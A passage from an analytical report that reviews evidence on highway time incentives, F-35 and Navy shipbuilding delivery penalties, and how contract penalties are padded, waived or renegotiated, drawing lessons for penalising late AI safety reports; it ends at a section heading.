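The statistical evidence for a density problem is also weaker than it looks, because Rister and Wang's tests treat 9,567 density samples as independent. The samples come from at most 51 projects, with an average of about 250 per project with time incentives and 120 per project without. Samples from the same project share a crew, a plant and a recipe, so the 250th adds much less information than the first.

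If differences between projects explain only 5% of the variation in whether a sample falls in the penalty range, and every project in a group supplied the same number of samples, the five-point gap in density would be barely significant. If they explain 10%, the gap could easily be due to chance. Accounting for these differences also weakens the reassuring results, because 51 projects are too few to rule out a moderate rise in failures on any of the four properties.

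Across all four properties combined, 21 of the 26 projects with time incentives earned more in bonuses for materials than they lost in deductions, compared with 14 of the 25 others. This difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. It is compatible with the density figures because a project counts as a success however small its net bonus, and a few large projects can account for many of the failed samples.

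Rister and Wang also compared the smoothness of the new roads, for which Kentucky pays separately. Contractors received an average of 108.5% of the standard payment on 20 projects with time incentives and 107.5% on 15 without. Each project counts once here, so the problem of related samples doesn't arise. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 percentage points worse to 6.6 points better with time incentives, which rules out a large loss of smoothness but not a modest one.

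The contractors had a strong financial reason to put speed first. The largest time bonus on these projects was $5.3 million, while the largest bonus for materials was $95,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about rewarding one task at the expense of another implies that quality would suffer, yet most of the quality measures held up. One reason may be that the material payments understate what good work was worth to the contractor. If an agency rejects a section of road, the contractor has to spend days redoing it, which reduces the time bonus. An AI developer would lose no time over a thin safety report that nobody sends back.

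### How long the roads last

Some defects don't appear in tests on a new road. El-Gafy (2014), in *Evaluating the Financial Cost and Impact on Long-Term Pavement Performance*, looked for them in Michigan by tracking how quickly pavements wore out. The study paired 15 projects that had time incentives with 15 that had none, matching each pair by type of route, work, paving material and quality incentive.

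Michigan rates the damage on each stretch of road with a distress index, and a pavement reaches the end of its life at 50 points. Most of the roads were well below that score, so El-Gafy fitted a curve to at least three years of readings for each project and extended it to 50. The projected life averaged 18.3 years for projects with time incentives and 12.6 years for those without.

The evidence for an advantage of almost six years is thin. The road with incentives had the longer projected life in 11 of the 15 pairs. El-Gafy gives a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if incentives made no difference. Recalculating from the 15 published pairs gives about 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The projections also extrapolate from only a few years of data, in one case to 32 years. El-Gafy warns that they tend to be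 too high because roads deteriorate faster as they age.

It is also unclear how much the incentives in this sample made contractors hurry. Eleven of the 15 projects used lane rental, a charge for closed lanes, and El-Gafy found no evidence that Michigan's lane rental projects finished earlier than comparable ones. For those 11 pairs, the difference in projected life was not significant (17.2 years against 12.6, p = 0.21). The other four pairs used incentives to complete a stage or open the road by a set date. The incentive road had the longer projected life in all four, but four pairs are too few to support a conclusion.

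The study is therefore mild evidence against serious hidden damage. It doesn't prove that deadlines make roads last longer, because agencies tend to use time incentives on important roads, where they may also supervise more closely and attract better contractors. Still, of the highway comparisons, only this one could detect defects that inspectors missed, and it found no sign of them.

### What people on site thought

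Fick and colleagues also asked highway agencies about quality. In *Results for the E-mail Interview Form*, an appendix to their study, 5 of 32 agencies reported quality problems that they blamed on acceleration under time incentives. Rister and Wang cite an earlier survey of 39 states in which none thought quality had suffered. Officials who chose time incentives may be inclined to defend them, so even five reports of problems deserve some weight.

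The researchers then interviewed 42 construction professionals in six states. On average, the interviewees thought that time incentives left quality unchanged. Only four of them were contractors' field staff, and most of those four rated the effect as slightly harmful. The appendix suggests that agency officials and contractors' managers judge quality almost entirely by the specification, while field staff know about blemishes that meet the specification and that an untrained eye would miss.

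Four people are too few to settle the question, but the explanation matters for AI safety. The engineers who run a developer's tests would know whether they had tried hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or had stopped once they had done what was required, but a manager or regulator reading the finished report might not.

Some state field staff in Minnesota believed that quality had fallen on A+B and lane rental projects. Both contract types attach a monetary value to each day, so contractors would probably be most tempted to skimp on them. The appendix calls these reports anecdotal and gives no measurements to confirm them.

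The 42 professionals broadly agreed that contractors worked longer hours on projects with time incentives. They also thought that contractors planned the work better and came up with new methods more often. Long shifts may tire crews and lead to mistakes, while better planning can prevent them, and the interviews can't separate the two effects. The research team also observed that contractors put their most experienced people on the jobs with the most money at risk. If so, comparisons with ordinary projects will make time incentives look better for quality than they are, and the contractors' other projects may get weaker crews, a possibility none of the studies examined.

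An AI developer might respond in the same way. If a law fined it only for late reports on its most capable models, the developer could move its best testers to those reports and give its other models less attention.

### Accidents

Haste can also endanger workers. The appendix mentions a 1987 publication in which a project with time incentives had eight times as many work-related accidents as one without. It argues that agencies would not have kept using such contracts if that were normal. That seems a reasonable guess, though agencies might also keep using them because drivers like shorter delays and contractors bear much of the risk.

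*Transportation Construction Work-Zone Safety Impact on Time-Related Incentive Contracting Projects* (Pyeon and Kim, 2017) studied road crashes at 19 California highway projects with time incentives and 13 without. Pyeon and Kim mapped police crash records onto the projects and counted the crashes on each stretch of highway before, during and after the work.

On projects with incentives, crashes averaged 4.3 before construction, 5.6 during it and 4.2 afterwards. On projects without them, the averages were 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. Neither set of changes was statistically significant, and Pyeon and Kim report no evidence of harm.

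However, a rise in crashes of about 30% during construction would matter if it were real, and this study had little chance of confirming it. The projects ranged from a 20-day resurfacing job to a tunnel repair that took more than three years, so crash counts varied enormously. Pyeon and Kim also tested each group separately, but not whether crashes rose more in one than in the other. They acknowledge that their sample, roughly a tenth of California's incentive projects, was small, and recommend at least 30 projects of each type. The study does not cover injuries to workers or the quality of the road they built.

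### The inspector in every study

The buyer checked the work on all of these roads. In California, a project engineer randomly checks materials and monitors whether the contractor follows the plans, and every bidder posts a bond worth 10% of its bid. Kentucky routinely tests asphalt and adjusts the contractor's pay based on the results. In Michigan, most projects with time incentives also had separate quality incentives.

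The contractors also knew exactly what they had to achieve. In Kentucky the target for air voids was 4%, and a density between 92% and 93.9% earned full pay. Two engineers testing the same core should get much the same result. There is no comparable figure for how hard a developer should try to elicit a dangerous ability from a model.

The researchers relied on inspectors' measurements, so they mostly studied the work that contractors had least reason to skimp on. A contractor who wanted to cut corners without being caught would skimp on something nobody tested, which neither the deductions nor the asphalt samples would reveal. Michigan's damage ratings could eventually reveal it, because badly built roads crack. But if an AI developer used a weak test for a rare catastrophic ability, there might be no such sign before a disaster.

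None of the studies compares inspected roads with uninspected ones, so we can't tell how much inspection did to prevent skimping. Contractors may never have been tempted to skimp, perhaps because the deadlines were loose or because they wanted more work from the same agency. The highway evidence still makes it less likely that a late charge ruins quality when a competent buyer inspects the work. But the density results suggest that a hurried crew may let standards slip even on something it knows the state will measure, if the deduction is small compared with the time bonus.

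In the survey by Fick and colleagues, 70% of responding agencies said time incentives affected how many staff they needed during construction. Agencies commonly paid overtime, added staff or hired consultants. One recommendation in the appendix was to give each A+B project a resident engineer and two project managers, one for the day shift and one for the night. A regulator that fined AI developers for lateness without hiring anyone to examine their tests would be trying something none of these highway studies covers.

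## Delivery penalties and defects in weapons programmes

An inspector protects quality only if the buyer acts on what the inspector finds. A highway agency can make a contractor redo a bad stretch of road. The Pentagon has a harder time making Lockheed Martin fix defects in the F-35 fighter jet, because it can't buy the jet from anyone else. The F-35 contracts tie money to delivery dates, and government staff oversee production, yet for years the Pentagon has accepted aircraft that were late and did not fully meet the specification.

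The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) that Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The main cause was Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new computers and software that was about three years behind schedule. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably. Lockheed was also short of parts, and in February 2025, 52 aircraft that no longer fitted on the production line were waiting for them.

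These are the latest public figures. GAO completed its next production report on 25 June 2026, but the Pentagon blocked its release, saying it contained sensitive but unclassified information. The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026) reports that this had not happened since the annual reviews began in 2005. Four congressional committees received the report. According to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026), the British government, a partner in the programme, had not seen it by September.

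### A fee that shrinks each day

Lockheed earns a percentage of each aircraft's cost as basic profit and can earn incentive fees on top. Under the contract for production lots (batches) 12 to 14, one of these fees rewarded on-time delivery. The fee fell with each day of delay, but Lockheed could still earn part of it on an aircraft up to 60 days late.

The real amounts are confidential. Suppose the full fee was $600,000 per aircraft and fell by $10,000 for each day of delay. Lockheed would earn $300,000 for an aircraft 30 days late and nothing for one 60 or more days late. If an aircraft was already 238 days late, Lockheed would lose no more of the fee by taking another month.

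Lockheed delivered lots 13 and 14 between 2021 and 2024 and earned a large percentage of the punctuality fee for them, even though it delivered aircraft late. GAO objects that the Pentagon was rewarding lateness. That objection is only partly fair, because a fee that shrinks with each day of delay gives a contractor less reason to rush than one that disappears at the deadline. If the whole $600,000 depended on a single date, a contractor about to miss it by a day could gain the full amount by rushing the final checks, compared with $10,000 under the shrinking fee.

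The more serious weakness is that the fee stops putting pressure on Lockheed once an aircraft is 60 days late. In 2023, the average delay was already 61 days. By 2024 it was nearly four times the 60-day limit, so the fee gave Lockheed no reason to hurry or cut corners on an aircraft that late.

The original terms for lots 15 to 17 were looser. Lockheed had a 15-day grace period before the fee began to fall, and could earn part of it on aircraft up to 75 days late. With the same made-up figures, Lockheed would earn $450,000 instead of $300,000 for an aircraft 30 days late.

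### How Lockheed got a second chance at the fee

Even under these terms, officials at the Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers the contracts, projected that the TR-3 delays would cost Lockheed the vast majority of its fee for on-time delivery on lots 15 to 17.

The programme then changed the contract to redirect over $100 million of unearned fees to improving Lockheed's software laboratories. Over $100 million more went to repairs, hardware for TR-3 and a new set of sensors, and equipment for testing TR-3. GAO says the Pentagon could have saved taxpayers millions of dollars by keeping the money.

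There was a reasonable case for spending the money this way, because the programme believed these problems were causing the delays. If the laboratories were too small, withholding money from Lockheed would not have made them bigger. But the company learned that the programme might offer it another way to earn a fee it had lost. If a contractor expects to recover half of any lost fee through other work at a similar profit, a $600,000 fee gives it only as much incentive as a $300,000 one. Because the redirected money paid for real work, Lockheed probably gained less than the full amount.

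GAO recommended that the Pentagon rethink the fees, and the Pentagon agreed. As of February 2026, the Pentagon expected to finish reviewing the aircraft and engine fees that September, according to GAO's record of progress on its recommendations.

A similar change could weaken a penalty on an AI developer. If a regulator let a company spend its fine on its own safety team, the money might do some good, but a company that had already planned that spending would lose very little.

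### Aircraft that could not fight

From July 2023, the Pentagon refused new F-35s because the TR-3 upgrade was not ready. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its own facilities. A year later the Pentagon began accepting them, although they still could not fly in combat. Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025) estimates that potentially more than 100 jets, worth some $9 billion, might otherwise have stayed parked.

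GAO calls this provisional acceptance. The military took the aircraft for training while Lockheed went on developing the combat software and working on the software's stability problems. Programme officials said that leaving so many jets at the contractor's sites was too risky. If something had damaged many of them at once, they would have been hard to replace.

The Pentagon had accepted 36 of the upgraded F-35s by mid-September 2024 (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). By May 2025, it had accepted 174 jets that were not ready for combat, including all those that had been in long-term parking because of TR-3.

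The programme withheld about $5 million for each jet, or about $870 million for all 174 if the rate stayed the same. It would release portions of the money as Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. Forecast International's figures imply that each jet was worth roughly $90 million, so the Pentagon withheld only about 6% of each jet's value even though the jets were not fit for combat.

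That $5 million still gave Lockheed a reason to finish the software. But the Pentagon had given up its stronger threat, refusing the aircraft altogether, before the software was ready. The programme had also kept planning for high production rates while TR-3 was incomplete, which helped create the backlog it then felt obliged to accept.

Provisional acceptance also affects the delivery figures, because a buyer can always shorten the recorded delay by accepting a less capable product. The 110 deliveries in 2024 appear to include aircraft that could not yet fight. If the delay had been measured until each jet was ready for combat, the average would have been well over 238 days.

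The practice continued after TR-3. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reports that by June 2026 Lockheed had delivered jets to the US Marine Corps without any radar, because a new radar was late.

An AI regulator might make a similar compromise by accepting a thin safety report on the understanding that the developer would complete the tests later. If the model was already on sale, the developer would have little reason to hurry. Unlike the Pentagon, the regulator probably wouldn't be holding any of the developer's money.

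### Forty variances on each aircraft

A major variance request is a contractor's request to deliver an aircraft that does not fully meet the contract's specification. Lockheed has delivered every lot with some of these variances. The number per aircraft has fallen over the life of the programme, but has averaged about 40 since lot 10, delivered in 2018.

The same variance can affect hundreds of aircraft, so GAO also counts distinct variances. By March 2025 there had been 830, of which 475 were still open, some after 15 years. The programme said it planned to close them all but had no specific dates.

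The other 355 may not all be repairs. The programme closes a variance once Lockheed has put the fix into production and started fixing the aircraft already delivered. It can also close one by accepting the flaw permanently in return for something else, such as a lower price. The number of open variances could therefore fall because Lockheed is fixing flaws or because the programme is accepting them.

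The count also does not measure how dangerous the flaws are. Some parts cracked or corroded earlier than expected, worked loose, or needed replacing before the 8,000 flight hours they were supposed to last. Programme officials told GAO that most variances were low risk, but could not produce data to support this. Their database did not record the risk, repair cost or repair time, which were scattered across hundreds of separate documents.

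In June 2025 the programme asked for more than $283 million to correct defects, including some behind the variances. When GAO recommended a proper system for tracking defects, the Pentagon cited the cost and said it would not build one until it better understood the benefits. Without such a system, a buyer can't easily tell whether a particular contract has led to worse work.

### Did the late fees cause the defects?

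In 2024, Lockheed missed its F-35 delivery deadlines by almost eight months on average. A firm that cuts corners to meet a deadline should at least come close to meeting it, so the faults in the aircraft are probably not simply the result of Lockheed hurrying to earn a fee.

Programme officials attribute the variances largely to another likely cause, concurrency, which means producing an aircraft while still developing it. The F-35 entered production in 2006, and the original development programme ended only in March 2024. When tests revealed a weak part, Lockheed had already built aircraft containing it. Durability tests, which simulate years of use, revealed many of the variances. Careful assembly often would not have prevented these problems, because the part itself was inadequate.

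The officials' explanation somewhat suits Lockheed, but it also reflects badly on the programme, which chose concurrency deliberately. The explanation fits the timing too, since the average number of variances per aircraft stayed at about 40 from lot 10 onwards, and there is no sign in GAO's account that it rose as deliveries became later or as the fee terms changed.

The punctuality fee could still have contributed to the defects. GAO had no comparable F-35s built without the fee, and the programme's poor records make it hard to separate design flaws from careless work. Parts shortages also led workers to do some jobs away from their assigned stations, which could plausibly have caused mistakes. But the evidence that the fee caused the defects is very weak.

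Haste may have harmed the F-35 in a different way. The buyer planned to start production before the tests were complete, an approach known as concurrency, to get aircraft sooner. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it releases a model while still working out how to test it. A late fee on the safety report would not cause that risk, so removing the fee would not solve the problem.

The aircraft contract for lots 13 and 14 rewarded quality as well as speed. Lockheed could earn fees for delivering aircraft with full mission capability and for fewer defects in the first 90 days after delivery. A 90-day count may include a faulty display, but it will not include a part that cracks after several thousand flight hours.

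### What the engine maker earned

Pratt & Whitney, which makes the F-35's engine, had a different mix of incentives. It earned more if its engines passed specific quality tests and if it kept assembly hours down. Late deliveries reduced the total.

In 2024 the engine contractor delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68 days the year before. Penalties for lateness cost it more than $10 million over lots 14 to 16. It still earned 37% to 78% of the available fees, depending on the lot, which amounted to tens of millions of dollars.

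Suppose the company can earn up to $60 million in fees and earns $45 million for quality and fast assembly. If it then delivers every engine late and loses $10 million in penalties, it still keeps $35 million, or 58% of the maximum.

In GAO's view, the fees for assembly time more than offset the late penalties. The fees were meant to speed up delivery, since an engine that takes fewer hours to build should be ready sooner. But late parts were delaying the start of production by four months, so a company could assemble an engine efficiently and still deliver it months late. The Pentagon was therefore partly paying for speed at a stage that was not causing the delay.

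Quality looks better. Pratt & Whitney performed well on the tests that earned it money, and the contract agency reported some improvement in engine quality. The company identified seven major variances on the engine in 2024, compared with about 40 on each aircraft, but the comparison is rough because an engine is a much smaller part of the system.

The combination of late penalties and quality tests did not visibly ruin the engines, which is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a buyer can reward speed more safely when it can also measure quality. This does not prove that the quality payments worked, because GAO had no engines built without them for comparison. The company may also have focused on the tests that earned a fee and neglected other checks.

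### Why the Pentagon keeps paying

Lockheed also maintains the F-35 fleet and earns incentive fees for that work. In June 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon had paid the company over $114 million of the about $269 million in fees available for 2020 to 2023. Over the same period, measures of readiness and parts supply mostly stagnated or got worse.

One measure was the full mission capable rate, the share of aircraft that can perform all their missions. Lockheed began to earn a fee at rates far below those the armed services required. Officials said it was difficult to demand more, partly because Lockheed had "a lot of leverage in negotiations" and partly because different services and countries wanted different things.

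The programme and Lockheed then adjusted the measured rates to exclude problems that were not the company's fault, such as maintenance the military had put off. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher payment band. GAO estimates that without the adjustments, the readiness fees would have been about $30 million instead of more than $55 million, and the supply fees about $30 million instead of more than $59 million.

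The adjustments GAO examined appeared to follow the contract, and it would be unfair to charge a company for its customer's delays. But nearly half of the extra payments came from negotiating over the result, and the payments did not depend on keeping more aircraft ready to fly.

In 2024 the programme lowered one supply target from 82% to 77% because the actual figure had recently been 76%. It eventually paid Lockheed an incentive of over $3 million. Officials said the incentive was partly meant to keep the company engaged in talks about the next contract, and that the amount was insignificant compared with a $1.6 billion contract. Road-building agencies also waive penalties, but they rarely depend on one contractor for decades.

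GAO suggests that future maintenance contracts could penalise poor performance, set higher thresholds or drop incentive fees. Penalties might help, but the same company would have to agree to them, and it would have the same leverage.

Governments could end up in this position with AI. A defence ministry that relied on one developer's models for its daily work would be reluctant to suspend them over an inadequate safety report. A regulator independent of the ministry would have less to lose by enforcing the rule, but the rest of the government might still put pressure on it. Who judges the work is therefore important, as well as how large the penalty is.

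### Ships with thousands of open defects

The US Navy has also accepted a lot of unfinished work. GAO's November 2013 report *Navy Shipbuilding* gives the number of builder-responsible defects that were still uncorrected at delivery. The table includes some of the worst and best cases.

| Ship | Uncorrected defects at delivery |
|---|---|
| LHD 8, an amphibious assault ship | More than 12,000 |
| CVN 77, an aircraft carrier | More than 8,000, plus about 3,900 that the crew found |
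| LPD 22, an amphibious transport ship | 3,338 |
| LPD 24, from the same class | 1,136 |
| LPD 23, from the same class | 556 |
| T-AGM 25, a missile-tracking ship | 67 from sea trials, plus about 600 others |
| Mobile Landing Platform, a sea-based cargo transfer ship | 3 |
| T-AKE 14, a supply ship | 0 |

The defect totals are only a rough guide to quality. An aircraft carrier has far more that can go wrong than a supply ship, and a missing cable tag can count as one defect, the same as a fire sprinkler blocked by a pipe.

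Inspectors found almost 70% of LHD 8's defects before or during the builder's own sea trials, so inspection was not the main weakness. The ship was over a year and a half late, mainly because of Hurricane Katrina, a strike and problems with its machinery controls, and the Navy decided to accept it despite the defects. The builder then spent several months checking which of its cables were routed correctly. The Navy accepted the aircraft carrier with about 7% of its compartments unfinished because it wanted to use the ship for training.

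Refusing to accept a defective ship can work. In May 2011, inspectors recommended that the Navy not accept T-AGM 25 until it had passed another trial, because almost none of its major systems were in satisfactory condition. The builder did more work and ran another trial of its own, and the inspectors then tested the ship again. The ship still had several hundred defects when the Navy accepted it in January 2012, but the builder had been made to demonstrate key equipment first.

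Such refusals seem to be rare. According to experts cited in Roll Call's *Navy routinely buys defective ships* (2019), the Navy had declined a ship because of defects only once in at least 15 years. The article also notes that the Navy had become better at fixing the most serious problems, and that there was no evidence of a ship defect directly injuring or killing anyone.

Many defects are fixed after delivery. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017) followed six ships, worth $6.3 billion in total, from delivery until the Navy handed them to the operational fleet. Over that period, significant construction defects fell from 363 to 45, and the number of systems below the minimum working standard fell from 139 to 54. GAO did not choose the ships as a representative sample, but they show that work left unfinished at delivery can still be completed later.

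More worryingly, GAO found in 2016 that the Navy paid to fix the vast majority of builders' defects discovered after delivery. A builder therefore had less to lose from a defect that stayed hidden until then than from one that an inspector found earlier. Even a defect that inspectors found could lead to later failures if the builder fixed only the immediate fault. Inspectors found bad welds on the mast of the destroyer DDG 107, and the builder satisfied them that it had dealt with the problem, but in February 2011 welds failed in another part of the mast during a training exercise. Investigators blamed poor workmanship and weak quality checks, among other causes.

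Navy policy said that ships should be free of defects but did not specify which defects builders had to correct or by when. GAO recommended in 2013 that the Navy clarify the policy, and later closed the recommendation as not implemented. In *Supervisors of Shipbuilding* (2022), GAO repeated its finding that the Navy regularly accepted incomplete ships with significant defects.

Like the F-35 case, these cases do not show that penalties for lateness made builders careless. GAO does not compare ships with and without such penalties, and it gives other reasons for the delays. In several cases the buyer, rather than the builder, was in a hurry.

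### Ships that arrived with few defects

The Navy got much better results with its T-AKE supply ships. The last of them, T-AKE 14, arrived in 2012 with no defects left for the builder to correct.

Its contract gave the builder a strong financial reason to avoid mistakes. For the last five ships, the Navy switched from a fixed-price-incentive contract, under which the buyer and builder typically share cost overruns, to a firm fixed price, under which the builder bears them. If bad welding costs $10 million to redo, the builder loses $5 million when the two sides share the cost equally, and the full $10 million under a firm fixed price. But the builder pays only for bad work that somebody finds, as with a contractor's bond.

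This is the clearest case here of financial incentives favouring quality, but the contract can't explain all of the improvement. The quality of the ships had improved before the Navy changed the terms, which helped make a firm fixed price acceptable. The builder had also learned from earlier ships in the class and worked with a leading commercial shipbuilder to improve its methods. The new contract may have helped keep quality high, but how much it helped is unclear from GAO's account.

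The Mobile Landing Platform had only three open defects, all waiting for parts. Its builder attributed much of this to finishing the design and production planning before starting construction. F-35 production, by contrast, began before the design was finished.

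## How deadlines and penalties are padded, waived and renegotiated

When Lockheed stood to lose most of its fees for on-time delivery because of delays, the F-35 programme let the company earn some of the money through other work. Road contractors rarely have that much leverage, but they can often avoid a late charge without building faster. They may start with a generous deadline, promise a date they don't intend to keep, get extra days added, or persuade the engineer to waive the charge.

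This kind of gaming doesn't change the road itself. It also gives a contractor less reason to cut corners if it can get more time.

### Generous deadlines

State engineers often base their estimate of how long a job should take on the pace of an average contractor. Rister and Wang report that in Florida this meant a good contractor could beat the estimate with little or no extra labour and equipment. If the state allows 100 days and pays a $10,000 bonus for each day saved, a firm that normally takes 80 days collects $200,000 for working at its usual speed.

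Florida responded by cutting its contract times by 20% and saw no major delays in completion. That suggests many of the old deadlines had a lot of slack, although Rister and Wang give no figures for late projects and don't say whether quality changed.

Other states also paid bonuses regularly. In an Iowa study that Rister and Wang summarise, 35 states had used time incentives, and 22 states said they paid the maximum bonus 90% of the time. Virginia paid a bonus on all 16 projects reviewed in another survey. Contractors may have worked harder to earn these bonuses, but loose deadlines would produce the same payment record.

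Slack is useful, though, because it lets contractors absorb a late delivery or a broken machine. They usually plan to finish with about 5% of the time left. A state that removes all the slack stops wasting money, but makes slower or unluckier contractors more likely to rush.

AI developers that set their own target dates can pad them more than road builders can, because no outside engineer estimates how long the work should take. A late fee would give developers a reason to choose later dates.

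### Bidding one day

A+B contracts should reduce padding, because bidders compete to promise fewer days. But if the late charge is low, bidders can profit by promising a deadline they don't expect to meet, as the one-day bids on some of California's first A+B contracts showed.

Suppose a state counts each promised day as $10,000 when it compares bids for a road, but charges only $6,000 for each day late. The job will take 100 days. A contractor that promises to finish in one day improves its bid by 99 × $10,000, or $990,000, compared with one that promises 100. It later pays 99 × $6,000, or $594,000, in late charges. The false promise leaves it $396,000 ahead, so it can raise its price and still win without building the road any faster.

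Bajari and Lewis report that in its later contracts, California set the late charge equal to the value of a promised day, so contractors gained nothing from a false promise. It also kept the bonus for finishing early below that value. Otherwise, a contractor could have profited by promising too many days and then collecting the bonus.

California can also ask a winning bidder for a convincing timetable and try to disqualify an unrealistic bid, but it generally avoids disqualifying bidders because that can lead to costly lawsuits. Changing the charge worked better because it removed the reason to bid a single day without requiring an official to prove that a promise was false.

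The same arithmetic would apply if a government favoured AI suppliers that promised early safety reports. A supplier would have reason to promise a date it could not meet unless the late charge was at least as large as the advantage it gained from the promise.

### Extra days during the work

Minnesota's deadlines count only the days a contractor could reasonably have worked. If bad weather or a design error makes work difficult, the project engineer may decide not to count the day, even if the contractor gets something done. Each uncounted day moves the deadline back, so a contractor has a reason to argue for as many as possible.

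Lewis and Bajari checked whether contractors were escaping penalties by getting days excused. If they were, projects that finished exactly on time should have had unusually many excused days, but they had about as many as early and late projects. Some engineers were more generous than others, but Lewis and Bajari found no clear sign that particular firms received special treatment.

California's records are similarly reassuring. Contractors on A+B projects faced higher late charges, so they had more to gain from excused days. But after adjusting for differences between projects, Bajari and Lewis found that these contractors received slightly fewer weather days than others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

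Changes to the plans are harder to handle. If the agency alters the design, the contractor may have a good case for more time, but it may also ask for more than the change requires. Drawing on a survey published in 1992, Rister and Wang report that when projects in Maryland ran late, contractors pointed to changes in the plans as grounds for dismissing the charge, and some filed legal claims. Officials said the state had never collected a disincentive, and they doubted that it ever would.

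Maryland had nevertheless paid bonuses, including on projects that cut the contract time by up to 200 days. In practice, contractors there could gain by finishing early and risked little by finishing late.

Some of the contractors' claims were probably fair. One Maryland project stopped for almost two years because a utility company was slow, and most highway departments have no legal power to make a utility hurry. Maryland officials concluded that time incentives worked best when they covered only a critical part of a project. Researchers in Texas recommended using them only for short, urgent jobs with a clean set of plans and little chance of changes. Safety tests on a new AI model would often not meet that last condition, because testers may discover partway through that they need to investigate something else.

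An owner can also lose its right to the money through poor paperwork. *Timing of Liquidated Damages Recovery and Related Liability Issues* (Assaad and Abdul-Malak, 2020) compares six standard construction contracts. It concludes that an owner can collect only for delays the contractor has no valid excuse for, and that most of the contracts first require some formal notice or decision.

The British JCT contract requires three documents before the owner can deduct damages for late work: a certificate that the work is unfinished, a notice that the owner may claim damages, and a notice that it intends to withhold money. These steps protect contractors from surprise deductions, but they also mean that a contractor who is clearly late can owe nothing because the owner missed a step.

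### Waivers once the road is open

About a third of the Minnesota contracts finished late, but the state charged damages on only 24% of those, or roughly 8% of all contracts. These charges ranged from $500 to $29,000. Lewis and Bajari explain that engineers often waived the charge during the project, once they believed drivers could safely use the road.

The 24% figure makes the threat of a penalty look weaker than it was. Suppose ten contractors are behind schedule and five learn that the engineer will waive the charge. Those five have little reason to hurry, so they finish late. Of the other five, four speed up and finish on time, and one finishes late and pays. The state collects from only one of the six late contractors, though it was prepared to charge five of the original ten.

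Lewis and Bajari used their model to correct for this. They estimate that the penalty was really in force on 45% of all contracts and on about 81% of those that finished right at the deadline. The estimate assumes that waivers were essentially random, which is questionable if engineers based them on the state of the road, although Lewis and Bajari found only a weak link between waivers and contract features. They also estimate that the modest net benefit of Minnesota's penalties would have more than doubled if enforcement had been certain.

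But collecting every charge would not always make sense. The charge exists because roadworks delay drivers, and once the road is open, the remaining work may cause little delay. For similar reasons, several standard contracts end the late charge at "substantial completion", when the owner can use the work for its intended purpose.

Substantial completion is harder to judge for a safety report. A developer might finish 90% of its tests by the deadline, but the missing 10% could cover the model's most dangerous ability. A regulator would have to understand the tests to know whether a waiver was harmless.

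### What Kentucky's payments could mean

From 1999 to 2002, Kentucky paid $10,868,395 in time incentives and collected $21,500 in disincentives, or about $500 paid for every dollar collected. There are at least three possible explanations.

- **Success.** Contractors may have sped up to earn the bonuses. Rister and Wang say the payments can be viewed as savings to the public, because the state based the daily rates on the cost of delays to drivers. That is true only if the contractors would otherwise have used all the time allowed.
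- **Slack deadlines.** If a contractor would have finished 30 days early anyway, a bonus of $10,000 a day costs the state $300,000 and saves drivers nothing.
- **Weak enforcement.** Some projects may have run late without paying, because engineers extended the deadline or waived the charge.

Two of the listed projects together received about $8.1 million, so the total is a poor guide to the typical project. Both used A+B bidding, and competition on completion time should have removed some of the slack from their deadlines.

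Seven projects paid the $21,500. Each paid less than the daily rate in its own contract, and five also earned a bonus. All seven contracts had separate hourly charges for closing lanes, so the payments were probably for keeping lanes closed a few hours too long. Kentucky may therefore have collected nothing for late completion.

The list shows no payment in either direction for another 13 projects. Kentucky had awarded ten of these since November 2001, so some may still have been under construction when Rister and Wang gathered their data. A project that finishes early enters the records sooner than one that runs late, which could make the programme look more successful than it was.

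Choosing between the three explanations would require knowing each original deadline, every extension and the reason for it, and every charge that an engineer waived. Similarly, if a regulator published only the total it had collected from AI developers, the public could not tell whether a total near zero meant that developers were punctual or that nobody was enforcing the rules.

### Why buyers let penalties go

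Collecting a penalty can cost a buyer more than the penalty is worth, especially if the contractor goes to court. The best evidence comes from Italy, where some courts are far slower than others. The public authority there deducts the penalty from the contractor's last payment, and a contractor who objects has to sue to get it back.

Decarolis, Mattera and Menon (2020), in *Delays at the Border*, studied Italian public works contracts awarded between 2002 and 2012. They compared neighbouring towns on opposite sides of court district boundaries, where conditions are likely to be similar but the courts can be very different. Civil cases took an average of 1,400 to 1,500 days in Varese, compared with 445 to 630 days in the four neighbouring districts. They also compared the same firm's performance in different districts, so the results don't simply reflect worse firms working where courts are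 slow.

Decarolis and his co-authors compared a court at the 75th percentile for trial length with one at the 25th. On a typical one-year contract, the slower court made relatively short delays about 24 days shorter and relatively long delays about 15 days longer.

To see why, suppose the penalty is €500 a day and suing costs €3,000 in a fast court and €15,000 in a slow one. A contractor that is ten days late loses €5,000. It might sue in the fast court, but in the slow one it would do better to finish on time. A contractor that is 100 days late loses €50,000, enough to justify suing in either court. In the slow court, the authority also faces a long and expensive case, so it may give the money back. The contractor can anticipate this and let the work run late.

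D'Alpaos, Moretto and colleagues (2013) also found that Italian suppliers had a stronger incentive to delay where courts were less efficient and where production costs were more volatile. *It is never too late*, an analysis of Italy's penalty rules, found no evidence that penalties of the wrong size caused the country's long delays. Together, these studies suggest that a higher daily penalty would achieve little if the authority was unwilling to defend it in court. None of this research measured the quality of the finished work.

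*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, by Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, found that more competent federal buying offices in the United States had fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason. More competent offices might enforce penalties more firmly, but they might also plan projects better and so have fewer disputes.

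There is less evidence on why individual officials punish some failures and excuse others. Girth (2014), in *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability*, noted that little research existed on the decisions public managers make once a contract is under way.

### A fair extension or a favour

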